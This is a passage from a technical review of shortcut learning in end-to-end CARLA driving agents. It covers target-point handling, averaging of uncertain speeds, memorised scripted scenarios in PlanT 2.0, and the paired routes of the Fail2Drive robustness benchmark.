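Removing the GRU raised the score on Longest6 v2 by 6.65 points, more than twice the larger of the two spreads given in the paper. In the supplement, Nguyen and colleagues report different spreads for the same averages, ± 3.52 for 34.05 and ± 1.80 for 42.13. The gain is still almost twice the larger of these. On Bench2Drive, the 2.3-point difference is more than four times the spread.

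The gain from three target points is less consistent. It is 2.0 points on Bench2Drive, again more than four times the spread, but only 1.4 points on Longest6 v2. That is half the spread of the agent with one target point, so it could be chance. The difference may be because many Bench2Drive routes are built around a single lane change or blocked lane, where the extra target points should matter most.

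Nguyen and colleagues credit the gain from removing the GRU mainly to fewer incoherent plans, which had spoiled several Longest6 v2 routes. That fits the change, but scaling the coordinates may have contributed as much, since it keeps a point 150 m away within a range the network can handle. The experiment changed both at once, along with where the point enters the network. They do not count cases of fixation separately, so the evidence that three points reduce it is the higher score and a few pictured scenes.

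### When a point counts as passed

Zimmerlin and colleagues had already tried giving TransFuser++ the next two target points instead of one. On 400 short routes in Town13, each with one scenario, this version had a Driving Score of 82, compared with 85 for the normal version. They appear to have trained the two-point version only once, but the normal version's score hardly varied between trainings, so the extra route information probably did not help by itself.

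The supplement by Nguyen and colleagues offers an explanation that doesn't involve the GRU. The agent keeps its target points in a queue and drops the current one when the car comes within a set distance of it, called the pop distance. With one target point, a pop distance of 7.5 m worked best. A larger distance removed the point while it was still useful for steering, and a smaller one made the next point appear too late for smooth planning.

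When the network receives several target points, a pop distance of 7.5 m is too large. Suppose the points are 30 m apart on a straight road. The current point is then always between 7.5 and 37.5 m away, and the next one is between 37.5 and 67.5 m away, far beyond most of the path that the network has to predict. The current point always gives a usable direction, so the network gains little in training from using the next one. With a pop distance of 3 m, the current point is in some frames almost under the car's bumper, where it gives very little information about the road ahead, and the network has to use points further along the route. Nguyen and colleagues found that, at 7.5 m, an agent with three points behaved as if it had only one.

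Nguyen and colleagues used a pop distance of 3 m in training and 5 m in testing, because 5 m gave the best scores. Later they added two rules. If two of the three target points are within 10 m of each other, the pop distance shrinks to 4 m, and if the next point is more than 50 m away, the current point replaces it. Together with a steering controller that adapts to sharp curves, these rules raised the Driving Score from 50.0 to 57.7 on Longest6 v2, but only from 94.0 to 94.7 on Bench2Drive. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the rules on a 2 km route in Town06, which is also a Longest6 v2 town, so part of the larger gain may be specific to these roads. The result also means the exact handling of target points still matters a lot on long routes, even for an agent designed to depend on them less.

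### Less steering toward the point, more route deviations

Nguyen and colleagues show how the planned path responds to the position of the current target point, which is close to the test of moving the point sideways on a straight road. Before the changes, the path followed the point almost exactly. Afterwards, it stayed in line with the lane and reacted much less to small differences in the point's position.

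A second result supports this. TransFuser v6 inherited three hand-written rules from TransFuser++, one of which smooths the target point's position with a filter. Without the rules, it scored 62 ± 5 on Longest6 v2 and 94.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 62 ± 1 and 95.2 with them. An agent that steered exactly for each point should do worse without the filter, when the points jitter by more than half a metre. But the test removed all three rules together, and there is no matching run of TransFuser++ without them.

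Most infractions became rarer with each improvement, but route deviations increased. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the agent no longer snaps back to the target points after leaving its route. They add in the supplement that this lost "recovering" behaviour had sometimes helped the older agent on long routes.

An agent that leaves its route halfway can get at most half of the possible Driving Score, because the deviation ends the run, while a collision with a pole lowers the score by 35%. Average scores on Longest6 v2 were still higher, so the reduction in incoherent plans and collisions more than made up for the extra deviations. On Bench2Drive, the extra deviations should lower scores only slightly, because a route of about 150 m leaves little distance for an error to grow to 30 m. An agent tuned only on Bench2Drive could therefore lose its ability to recover without any visible effect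 on its score.

### What the change means for earlier scores

The older agents had zero route deviations because they both received the target point and followed it closely. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the same kind of agent with the same kind of information deviated more often when it followed the point less closely.

On Longest6 v2, weakening the bias had the opposite effect on the Driving Score, raising it. On the 2023 routes, where target points were closer and no lanes were blocked, following the point did less harm and kept long runs from failing. Whether the bias raises or lowers a score thus seems to depend on the spacing of the points and what lies between them. Two agents that rely on the point to different degrees could rank differently on different benchmarks, even if neither is better at perceiving the road. Bench2Drive results are harder still to interpret because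 its default controller can itself steer toward the target point, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found.

### Learning the way back

TransFuser v6 scores 62 on Longest6 v2, while its expert scores 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of this remaining gap to limits of behavior cloning, such as compounding errors and the inability to return to the route. They name DAgger and reinforcement learning as promising next steps but did not test either.

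Their shifted views, though wider than those of 2023, don't fill this gap. The largest sideways shift *T*_max is half the difference between the width of the narrowest lane and the width of the car, and the largest rotation shrinks as the shift *T* grows:

$$T_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{lane}} - w_{\text{car}}), \qquad |R| \le 15^\circ\left(1 - \frac{|T|}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

The shifted car never crosses a lane line, so a car 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane shifts by at most 0.75 m. The view can turn by up to 15 degrees at the lane centre and up to 5 degrees at a shift of 0.5 m. The agent therefore practises correcting small errors within its lane, but not returning from the neighbouring lane after a failed merge or from the wrong road after a missed turn, the situations in which older agents relied on the target point.

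Training for these situations would need recordings or simulated driving that start outside the lane and include the right speed there. A shifted camera only changes the viewpoint, so the recorded speed is still that of an expert driving normally along its route. With DAgger, the policy would drive into these situations and the expert would supply both the path and the speed.

If the expert always returned to the route along the shortest line, the new recordings would again show a car heading almost straight for the next target point, and the network could relearn the shortcut. The expert would have to wait for gaps in traffic and go around obstacles, so that the target point alone no longer predicts its path. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because a reward for progress along the route also rewards driving straight at the next point. Penalties for collisions and for leaving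 the lane would have to outweigh that reward.

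## Slowing down by averaging uncertain speeds

The target point biases how an agent steers, and Jaeger and colleagues also found a bias in how fast it drives. When their agent was uncertain whether to keep going or stop, it often chose an intermediate speed that its expert never aims for. This prevented collisions, and the CARLA leaderboard of the time did not penalise the lost time.

### Four speeds in the expert, a continuum in the agent

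Jaeger and colleagues' expert always aims for one of four speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 km/h inside junctions, 7 km/h near pedestrians, and 0 when it has to stop. They plotted a histogram of these target speeds next to those the controller derived from the waypoints of their TransFuser with the transformer decoder and shifted views. The agent's speeds cover the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h, rather than only the expert's four values.

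Jaeger and colleagues attribute the difference to waypoints combining the car's path with its speed. The expert's path has one correct answer, because it follows the lane centre and changes lanes at fixed places, but several future speeds can be correct. For example, a green light ahead may stay green or turn red before the car arrives, and the camera image is the same in both cases. The network still has to output a single set of waypoints. Jaeger and colleagues show it slowing down at a green light and when a cyclist might cut in. In the cyclist case, the lower speed let the car stop in time.

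The uncertainty probably comes mostly from things the agent cannot see or that have not happened yet, rather than from inconsistent experts. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two experts three times each through the same hard-braking scenario. The rule-based PDM-Lite repeated its speed profile exactly, while Think2Drive, which learned by reinforcement learning, varied by about 3 m/s between runs. The expert of Jaeger and colleagues is also rule-based, so it is probably consistent too.

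Suppose the network gives a 60% chance to a future at 29 km/h and a 40% chance to a stop. The average is

$$0.6 \times 29 + 0.4 \times 0 = 17.4 \text{ km/h}$$

The waypoints for half a second and one second ahead are 4 m apart in the first future and at the same position in the other. Averaging puts them 2.4 m apart, which the controller converts to a target speed of 4.8 m/s, or about 17 km/h.

### The loss does not ask for an average

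TransFuser trains its waypoints with the L1 loss, and the best single answer under that loss is the median, not the mean. For any speed *v* between 0 and 29 km/h, the expected loss in the example is

$$0.6\,(29 - v) + 0.4\,v = 17.4 - 0.2\,v$$

This is smallest at *v* = 29, where it equals 11.6, compared with 13.9 at the average speed of 17.4. Squared error would be smallest at 17.4, but a network that minimised the L1 loss perfectly would keep driving at full speed until a stop became more likely than not, and then stop. The L1 loss alone therefore does not explain averaging.

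Intermediate speeds could still arise in other ways. A network's output changes gradually with its input, so it can't easily jump from 29 to 0 km/h as the chance of stopping passes one half, and will probably give a speed in between near that point. The median can also be an intermediate speed when there are more than two possible futures. With a 40% chance of 29 km/h, a 20% chance of 18 km/h and a 40% chance of 0 km/h, the median is 18 km/h, the least likely of the three.

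The histogram also compares two different quantities. The expert's bars are the speeds it aims for, while the agent's speeds are calculated from distances between predicted positions. A car braking from 29 km/h to a stop passes through every speed in between, so even a perfect copy of the expert's recorded positions would fill part of the gap between the bars. *PlanT 2.0* also distinguishes the speed a car is predicted to have, which waypoints give, from the speed it should aim for. Deriving the expert's speeds from its recorded waypoints with the controller's formula would make the histograms comparable. The histogram shows that the agent's target speeds are spread out, but not why. The scenes with the green light and the cyclist support the inference that uncertainty causes the spread.

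Another experiment by Jaeger and colleagues supports this. They let the network predict two sets of waypoints, trained only the set closer to the expert's on each frame, and added a classifier to choose between them. The network can then predict "go" with one set and "stop" with the other, so it is less likely to predict a speed in between. Collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.13 per kilometre. The Driving Score fell only from 49 to 47, partly because Route Completion rose from 90 to 96. Collisions with static objects doubled, so reduced hesitation doesn't explain all of the worse driving.

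### Separating the path from the speed

Jaeger and colleagues then split the output in two. One part of the network predicts the path as ten points spaced 1 m apart, regardless of when the car will reach them. This path gives a steering direction even when the car is stopped. The other part classifies the target speed, assigning a probability to each of the expert's four speeds.

The controller can turn the four probabilities into a single speed by choosing the most likely speed or by averaging all four speeds, weighted by their probabilities. With the weighted average, the car brakes fully once the probability of stopping passes a threshold, 50% in this test. The table shows the results for both methods on the LAV routes, with collisions given per kilometre.

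| Output | Driving Score | Route Completion | Vehicle collisions | Static collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path, most likely speed | 40 ± 1 | 88 ± 2 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path, weighted speed | 50 ± 3 | 88 ± 1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The two versions with a path differ only in how they choose a speed from the probabilities. They complete the same share of the route and steer about equally well, but the weighted version scores 10 points more and hits a third fewer vehicles. It gains by driving more slowly when its speed prediction is uncertain, not by seeing the road better.

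Averaging helps in the 60/40 example because it lowers the speed from 29 km/h, the most likely value, to 17.4 km/h. The expert's formula for its safety distance gives 6.7 m at the higher speed and 4.0 m at the lower one. The slower car also has more time to see whether the light changes or the cyclist pulls out.

Fewer vehicle collisions can account for the whole gain in score. An agent that completes 88% of a 1.5 km route drives 1.32 km and has about 1.65 vehicle collisions at the higher rate and 1.10 at the lower one. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.60, so the combined factors are 0.43 and 0.57. That is an increase of about a third, more than the measured increase of a quarter.

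Plain waypoints had the fewest vehicle collisions of all. Earlier work on TCP had already found that waypoints avoid collisions better than directly predicted steering and pedal values, and Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the hidden slowdown is the reason. Weighting the speeds did not fully replace this slowdown. On Longest6, switching from waypoints to a path with weighted speeds raised vehicle collisions from 0.64 to 0.88 per kilometre and lowered the Driving Score from 66 to 64. On the secret routes of the leaderboard, the final TransFuser++ scored 53, while a version with waypoints scored 62. Jaeger and colleagues could not explain this gap, which did not appear in the public towns.

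One detail of the training complicates the comparison. Jaeger and colleagues gave rare speeds more weight in the classification loss, which distorts the probabilities. If the true probability of speed *k* is *p_k* and its weight is *w_k*, the loss is smallest when the network predicts

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}$$

Zimmerlin and colleagues used class weights of 0.29 for stopping and 2.41 for 20 m/s in a later TransFuser++. These weights turn a true 60/40 chance of driving at 20 m/s or stopping into 93/7, which raises the weighted speed from 12 to 18.5 m/s. The speed predicted as most likely would remain 20 m/s until the true chance of having to stop reached 89%. Removing the class weights raised their Driving Score from 82 to 85 on 400 short routes. They think this is because braking frames include both uneventful waiting at red lights and emergency stops, so a low weight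 on all of them makes short stops easy to ignore. If stopping was also the most common class in the 2023 recordings, part of the weighted rule's advantage may have come from reducing the distortion that such class weights cause.

Jaeger and colleagues also slowed the car deliberately, because their agent sometimes predicted a speed too confidently and braked a few frames too late behind another vehicle. They first used label smoothing, a training method that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1, so that the weighted speed was always a little lower. For the final agent they dropped the smoothing and subtracted 2 m/s from the target speeds, which turns 29 km/h into about 22. On Longest6, where traffic is dense, they also lowered the threshold for full braking to 33%, so the car in the 60/40 example would stop.

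### Slow driving cost nothing

All these tests used the scoring of Leaderboard 1.0, the version current at the time. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists no penalty for driving slowly. Time matters only if the agent stays blocked long enough to trigger a shutdown or exceeds the time limit for the whole route. A 1.5 km route takes about three minutes at 29 km/h and just over five at 17.4 km/h. Both drives earn the same score if nothing goes wrong, while a single collision with a car lowers the score by 40%. An agent can therefore slow down whenever its speed predictions are uncertain without lowering its score, as long as it finishes within the time limit.

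Slow driving also made the scenario in which a pedestrian runs in front of the car almost harmless. The original *TransFuser* expert drove at 4 m/s and could stop in time if it braked once the pedestrian started to move. When Jaeger and colleagues doubled the speed, braking at that point was too late, so they had to make the expert slow to 2 m/s whenever a pedestrian was within 30 m ahead. Gerstenecker and colleagues call pedestrians irrelevant on Leaderboard 1.0 because agents drove so slowly. The first PlanT matched its expert's score there without receiving pedestrians as an input.

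Driving slowly all the time did not protect agents from other cars, though. The original TransFuser, trained on the 4 m/s expert, hit 2.45 vehicles per kilometre on Longest6, against 1.17 for the faster reproduction. The two agents also differ in other ways; for example, the reproduction has LiDAR coverage all around the car, which makes lane changes safer. But a car at half the speed also spends twice as long in traffic for each kilometre. Slowing down at the right moments seems to have helped Jaeger's agent with other vehicles.

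### Minimum speeds in Leaderboard 2.0

Leaderboard 2.0 compares the agent's speed with that of nearby vehicles and penalises it for falling too far behind. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty is applied after each quarter of the route and multiplies the score by a factor that can be as low as 0.7, depending on the speed difference. An agent that always drove far too slowly could lose about three quarters of its score (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Version 2.1 instead divides the score by 1 plus the sum of the penalties, which can reach 0.4 per quarter, so the lowest possible factor is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.38.

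These rules heavily penalize constant crawling. A few seconds of hesitation at a green light probably still bring little penalty, because they hardly change the car's speed relative to traffic over a quarter of a long route. Zimmerlin and colleagues left the speed comparison out of the score on their 400 short routes because its calculation does not suit them, so slow driving again carried no penalty there.

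Higher speeds weaken the old advantage more. PDM-Lite, the expert of Zimmerlin and colleagues, has target speeds of up to 72 km/h. If a model gives that speed a probability of 60% and stopping 40%, the average is 43 km/h. With firm braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 9 m to stop from that speed, compared with 25 m from 72 km/h and 1.5 m from 17.4 km/h. Averaging still shortens the stopping distance, but the car is no longer slow enough to stop in time if it reacts late.

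### What replaced plain waypoints

Many agents now predict the path separately and differ in how they handle speed. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept the speed classifier of TransFuser++ but had to adapt it to an expert that can choose any speed up to 20 m/s. They use eight speed classes and split each target speed between the two nearest. For example, a target of 3 m/s becomes 25% for the 0 m/s class and 75% for the 4 m/s class. But the network could also output these probabilities when it is unsure whether to stop or drive at 4 m/s, so the output no longer clearly shows when the agent is unsure.

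*PlanT 2.0* combines a path for steering with ordinary waypoints that only set the speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared this with the two older formats on the long Town13 routes, using the same network each time. The results below use a linear layer, the simplest way of generating the points.

| Output | Normalized Driving Score | Vehicle collisions | Static collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints for steering and speed | 8.1 ± 6.5 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
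| Path and speed classes | 21.3 ± 8.3 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Path and waypoints for speed | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Here plain waypoints led to the most vehicle collisions, the reverse of the 2023 result. One possible reason is that the planner reads the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, so it has less uncertainty to hedge against. Gerstenecker and colleagues credit the separate path, which gives the network a consistent steering signal even at a standstill. They think waypoints beat speed classes because they describe the next two seconds instead of a single speed. That advantage is uncertain because the 7-point gap is smaller than the spread in the speed-class version's scores, and speed classes scored slightly higher with one of the other two methods of generating the points.

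Some agents avoid the average by choosing one complete plan. The agent in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) scores combinations of 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles by how well they match the expert, picks the best, and uses the first speed in its profile as the target. This resembles the most-likely-speed rule that did badly in 2023, but one of the 256 profiles can be a gentle slowdown. The agent in *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) outputs a path of 20 points and a separate speed profile with ten steps.

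In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into a plan. Each run produces one plausible future instead of a compromise between several. They found that diffusion and separate path and speed outputs help in complementary ways, and that the combination gained most from additional training data. But diffusion alone does not make an agent cautious. In the 60/40 example, a planner that sampled the two futures in proportion to their probabilities would choose full speed six times out of ten.

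Aghajanzadeh and colleagues stopped imitating the expert's speed altogether. Their planning module, CLAP-AD, learns the path by imitation and then gives each candidate speed separate safety scores for collisions, red lights and stop signs. For lights and signs, the training score depends on how hard the car would have to brake to stop at the line,

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2\,d_{\text{stop}}}$$

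where *d*_stop is the distance to the line. At 10 m, a car at 29 km/h needs 3.2 m/s² and one at 17.4 km/h needs 1.2 m/s². The score is 1 while the braking is comfortable and falls to 0 when it becomes too hard. When driving, the agent keeps only the speeds whose scores all pass a threshold. It can then choose the highest of these, the median for a more defensive style, or the one closest to a speed the user requests. If no speed passes, it brakes.

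A designer can thus inspect and change how cautious the agent is. On Bench2Drive-Speed, a set of 48 routes with requested speeds, CLAP-AD attached to TransFuser v6 reached a speed-adherence score of 82.5, about 13 points above TransFuser v6 alone, but its Driving Score was slightly lower. One weakness of the collision scores is that their training labels come from the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which were responding to the expert's speed. If the ego vehicle had driven at another candidate speed, some of those vehicles would have braked or pulled out at a different moment.

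## Recognising a known scenario instead of reading the road

A shortcut can also come from the scene itself, which, unlike ego speed, past frames or target points, is not a separate input that researchers can remove before retraining the agent. CARLA's newer routes use 38 types of scripted scenario, such as roadworks in the lane or a parked car pulling out. Each script places nearly the same objects in nearly the same arrangement every time, and the rule-based expert responds with nearly the same manoeuvre. An agent can learn to recognise the script and repeat the expert's manoeuvre without working out which part of the road is free. Benchmarks such as Bench2Drive reuse the scripts from the training data, so this agent can score as well as one that does work it out.

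### A planner whose input researchers can edit

Testing a camera agent for this shortcut is hard. Moving a traffic cone requires changing the image and the LiDAR points consistently, and if the agent then reacts wrongly, the cause could be its perception or its planning.

PlanT 2.0 avoids both problems because its input is a list of the objects in the scene. Each vehicle, pedestrian, roadworks object, traffic light or stop sign is a box with a position, an orientation and a speed. The planner also receives 20 points along the route, 1 m apart, and a coarse image of the road layout. A researcher can remove a cone by deleting its entry. The list comes directly from the simulator, so a wrong reaction to a listed object can't be a perception error. Training takes only about six hours on two older graphics cards.

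*PlanT 2.0* argues that its findings probably apply to camera agents too, because most of the faults come from the recordings and the expert, PDM-Lite, which those agents share, but it does not test this. A camera agent could learn a different cue from the same recordings, since it also sees textures, shadows and backgrounds. The paper also notes that some faults may be specific to CARLA's scripts or to PDM-Lite.

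The planner's scores showed little sign of a fault. It had a Driving Score (DS) of 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 74.7 on Longest6 v2, where its own expert scored 73. Removing the image of the road layout did not lower its Bench2Drive score, which rose to 93.3, a change well within the variation between training runs. The researchers' explanation is that CARLA's scenarios vary little and an agent can often solve them without any awareness of its surroundings.

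### Roadworks as a trigger

In the standard roadworks scenario, a warning sign and a row of cones block the ego lane, and the expert moves into the next lane and back. The researchers edited this scene in three ways:

- They moved the roadworks to the opposite lane. The planned path still swerved as if they were in the ego lane.
- They moved the roadworks to the right of the ego lane, where the car could simply drive past. The path swerved again.
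- They left the sign in the lane and deleted the cones behind it. The path ran straight on, through the sign.

The planner had learned to swerve when cones were present, almost regardless of where they stood. The only static objects on its list come from roadworks scenarios, where the standard script places them in the ego lane. In the training data, the presence of cones therefore predicted a lane change just as well as their position did, so learning to use their position would not have lowered the loss.

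The planner had also memorised the shape of the swerve. When the researchers placed the car closer to the roadworks, the planned path was no steeper and ran into them. The expert, PDM-Lite, changes lanes the same way each time, and few scenarios require a lane change at all. If the expert always spreads a 3.5 m lane change over 20 m, for example, a car that copies this from 10 m away is only halfway across when it reaches the obstacle. Even from a normal distance, the planner sometimes grazed the obstacle, mostly by returning to its lane too early. The expert uses the same controller without grazing obstacles, so the fault is in the planned path. PDM-Lite passes obstacles so closely that a small error in copying it is enough to cause a collision.

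Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a similar fault in TransFuser++, an agent with a camera and LiDAR. The agent waits for a gap in oncoming traffic and moves out around the roadworks. It plans a path back to its own lane while the cones are in the camera image. Once they leave the image, although the LiDAR still detects them, the planned path stays in the wrong lane, where the car often hits oncoming traffic. Both agents rely on the cones, but for different parts of the manoeuvre.

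### The car's own heading as an all-clear

When oncoming traffic blocks the way around an obstacle, the expert waits in its lane and pulls out only once the road is clear. The recordings contain only correctly solved scenarios, so in them it is safe to go whenever the car is already turned towards the next lane. In those frames, the car's heading predicts the expert's speed as reliably as the oncoming cars do and is a much simpler signal.

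The researchers tested this in four obstacle scenarios with oncoming traffic by rotating the ego vehicle in steps and leaving every other object in place. At small angles the planner waited. Between about 10 and 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenarios, although the oncoming cars were still there.

Some of the reaction could come from the unfamiliar situation, since no expert ever stood still at 30 degrees to its lane with traffic approaching. But a planner reacting only to unfamiliarity would probably not switch at about the same angle each time. Training also included views from a slightly shifted and rotated car, which the researchers say reduced the effect but did not remove it at larger angles. An agent with this habit can't abandon a manoeuvre if an oncoming car speeds up or appears from behind a bend after the turn has started, because the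 agent still treats its own heading as a sign that the road is free.

### Braking before the parked car moves

In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle and forces it to brake. The planner often braked before the parked car had moved. It learned to do this from the recorded waypoints, which cover the next two seconds and so already show the expert slowing down while the other car is still parked. The planner can recognise the scenario in advance because its arrangement of parked cars is unique.

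Early braking then interferes with the script:

1. The script decides when the parked car pulls out based on the ego vehicle's speed.
2. A car that brakes early is slower, so the parked car starts later.
3. The ego vehicle therefore gets closer to the parked car than it did in any recording.

The researchers reproduced this by placing the ego vehicle at different distances. Down to about 6 m, the planned speed fell as the distance shrank, as it should. Below 6 m, the planner switched to 36 km/h, a normal driving speed. At that speed the car covers 6 m in 0.6 seconds. The missing ego speed, discussed earlier, makes this worse.

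The planner's training data contained no late cut-ins, so it had no example of continuing to wait. The data contained no collisions either, and after hitting something, the planner often kept accelerating and hit something else. This can be an advantage in CARLA, because a car that pushes its way out can finish its route, while one that stays put risks a shutdown for being blocked.

### Towns seen in training

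An agent can also become familiar with a place. The 20 official validation routes in Town13 are meant for agents that have not trained there. Three groups trained their agents both with and without Town13. The table shows their Normalized Driving Scores and Route Completion.

| Agent | Normalized Driving Score, with Town13 | Without Town13 | Route Completion, with Town13 | Without Town13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
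| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 13.4 ± 2.9 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
| TransFuser++ | 4.94 | 2.12 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| TransFuser v6 | 14.65 | 4.04 | 71.8 | 39.7 |

Each agent lost more than half its score. PlanT 2.0's loss was five times the spread between training runs. TransFuser v6 committed infractions at about the same rate per kilometre in both cases, so its loss came mostly from the distance it failed to cover.

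Leaving out Town13 removes scenario examples as well as streets from the training data, so this comparison does not by itself show that the agents had memorised the town. Zimmerlin and colleagues collected 194,000 of their 531,000 frames there, using short pieces of the validation routes. An agent trained on these frames has already met the test scenarios at the places where they occur in the test. Of the remaining frames, 198,000 come from Town12 and 139,000 from smaller towns that have only six older scenario types. Without Town13, the agent therefore loses about half of its examples of the newer scenarios.

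PlanT 2.0 has the same problem, because it uses an adapted version of this dataset and nearly 40% of its data came from Town13. After removing that data, the researchers repeated the remaining recordings until the dataset was as large as before. This kept the amount of training constant but reduced its variety, which they name as a possible reason for the drop. The confound probably applies to TransFuser v6 too, since adding a town also adds scenarios. All three agents generalise poorly from one set of recordings to another town, but the scores don't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar streets.

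Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found no such loss on short routes. They trained DrivoR, a camera agent, on Bench2Drive's recordings with and without Town11 and Town13, then tested it on the routes in those towns. Removing the towns left only 80% of the recordings, but the DS was 61.2, compared with 61.0 with the towns, and the success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%. They consider memorised geography unlikely to be the main explanation for the agent's score. However, the agent failed about three routes in four, so it had few successes to lose. A 150 m route also gives it far less road to remember than a 12 km one.

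They also replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, which show the road but not the current traffic. Its DS on all of Bench2Drive was 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras and 11.6 with neither. The stored features were still enough for it to complete all five routes of one scenario, in which a car joins the motorway from a slip road, because it always slowed down before the junction.

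### Experts that are easier to copy

The faults of PlanT 2.0 mostly come from an expert that acts the same way every time, sometimes for reasons the agent cannot observe. Camera agents have similar trouble with the PDM-Lite expert's braking for hidden pedestrians. Zimmerlin and colleagues reduced this problem by making the expert brake later.

They also tried training on only the frames in which the expert's target speed or path changed noticeably from the previous frame, plus a random 14% of the others. This kept 51% of the recordings and raised the share of frames with a change from roughly two in five to four in five. They doubled the number of passes through the data so that the network trained for equally long. On the leaderboard's secret test routes, the DS rose from 5.2 to 5.6. Identical agents can differ by more than a point there, so the result shows only that the discarded half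 was of little use. Recorded hours can therefore greatly overstate how many different situations a dataset contains.

Nguyen and colleagues went further and changed the expert so that it could react only to what the agent's sensors might also pick up. Their expert, LEAD, differs from PDM-Lite in several ways:

- It ignores road users outside the agent's camera view, and takes their size, the weather and the time of day into account when judging whether they are visible.
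- It obeys only traffic lights inside the camera view, and drives no faster than the nearby traffic, because the agent does not receive the speed limit as an input.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, while PDM-Lite brakes only when its exact calculation predicts a collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across their lane.

They recorded a dataset of the same size and in the same places as before, and trained the unchanged TransFuser++ on it. On Longest6 v2, the DS rose from 22.51 ± 4.42 to 34.05 ± 1.50, a gain of more than twice the larger spread. On Bench2Drive, it rose only from 83.56 to 84.94. The two experts drive about equally well, with a DS of 73 each on Longest6 v2 and of 97.0 and 96.8 on Bench2Drive.

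This is good evidence that an expert's score is a poor guide to how well an agent can learn from that expert. The experiment changed all the rules together, so it does not show which of them mattered. It also does not test whether the agent recognises roadworks any better, because Longest6 v2 does not contain the newer scenarios. The new rules needed tuning specific to CARLA, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work with human drivers or learned experts.

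### Fail2Drive's paired routes

The edits to PlanT 2.0's input tested its planned paths in single scenes, mostly without letting the car drive on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) extends the idea to a closed-loop benchmark that can also test camera agents. Its 200 routes in Town13 average 219 m and form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario or none, and the other contains an altered version. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the alteration.

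The altered routes use 17 new types of scenario, which fall into four groups:

- **Robustness.** Something irrelevant appears, such as roadworks beside the road, a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on an advertisement. The agent should drive on as normal.
- **Steering around unfamiliar obstacles.** Parked cars stand at odd angles, roadworks lack their sign or cones, or other objects block the lane.
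- **Braking for unfamiliar causes.** An animal crosses the road where a pedestrian normally would, the car in front brakes without brake lights, or stickers cover part of a stop sign.
- **New behaviour.** The road is completely blocked and the agent has to wait 60 seconds until it clears, or pedestrians walk along the lane ahead.

Agents are not allowed to train on the new scenarios or objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues added rules for these scenarios and objects to PDM-Lite to check that the routes are solvable. They tested seven learned agents, each with three evaluation seeds. The table gives DS, success rate (SR) and the change in their harmonic mean, 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR).

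| Agent | Main input | DS, standard | DS, altered | Success, standard | Success, altered | Change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3% | 27.6% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% | −15.1% |
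| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object list | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −25.0% |
| Extended expert | Simulator state | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.7% |

All seven learned agents did worse on the altered routes. Their success rate fell by 22.8% on average and the harmonic mean by 16.3%. These are relative changes, which *BLUE* (2026), a test of a language-based agent on the same routes, defines as the difference between the two scores divided by the standard score. The average success rate fell from 63 to 48 points. Some agents have a higher success rate than DS, which is possible only if a route can count as a success despite some penalties, probably those for driving slowly.

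The average DS fell by only about 9%. An agent that hits an obstacle and then finishes the route still earns 60 or 65 points for the route, but the success rate counts it as a failure. Reporting only DS would therefore hide much of the decline in performance.

PlanT 2.0 was the best learned agent on the standard routes, but its score dropped the most on the altered routes, where TransFuser++ scored higher. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions instead of having to recognise objects in images, but having those positions did not make it use them. Its drop could be slightly inflated, because the final version was trained on recordings from Town13 validation routes, which may have raised its score on the standard routes. This effect is probably small, because the benchmark's routes hardly overlap with those validation routes.

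### Which alterations hurt most

The drops varied widely across the four groups. The table shows the harmonic mean on the altered routes for the four strongest agents, with the relative change in brackets.

| Group | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |
| Braking | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
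| Steering | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| New behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

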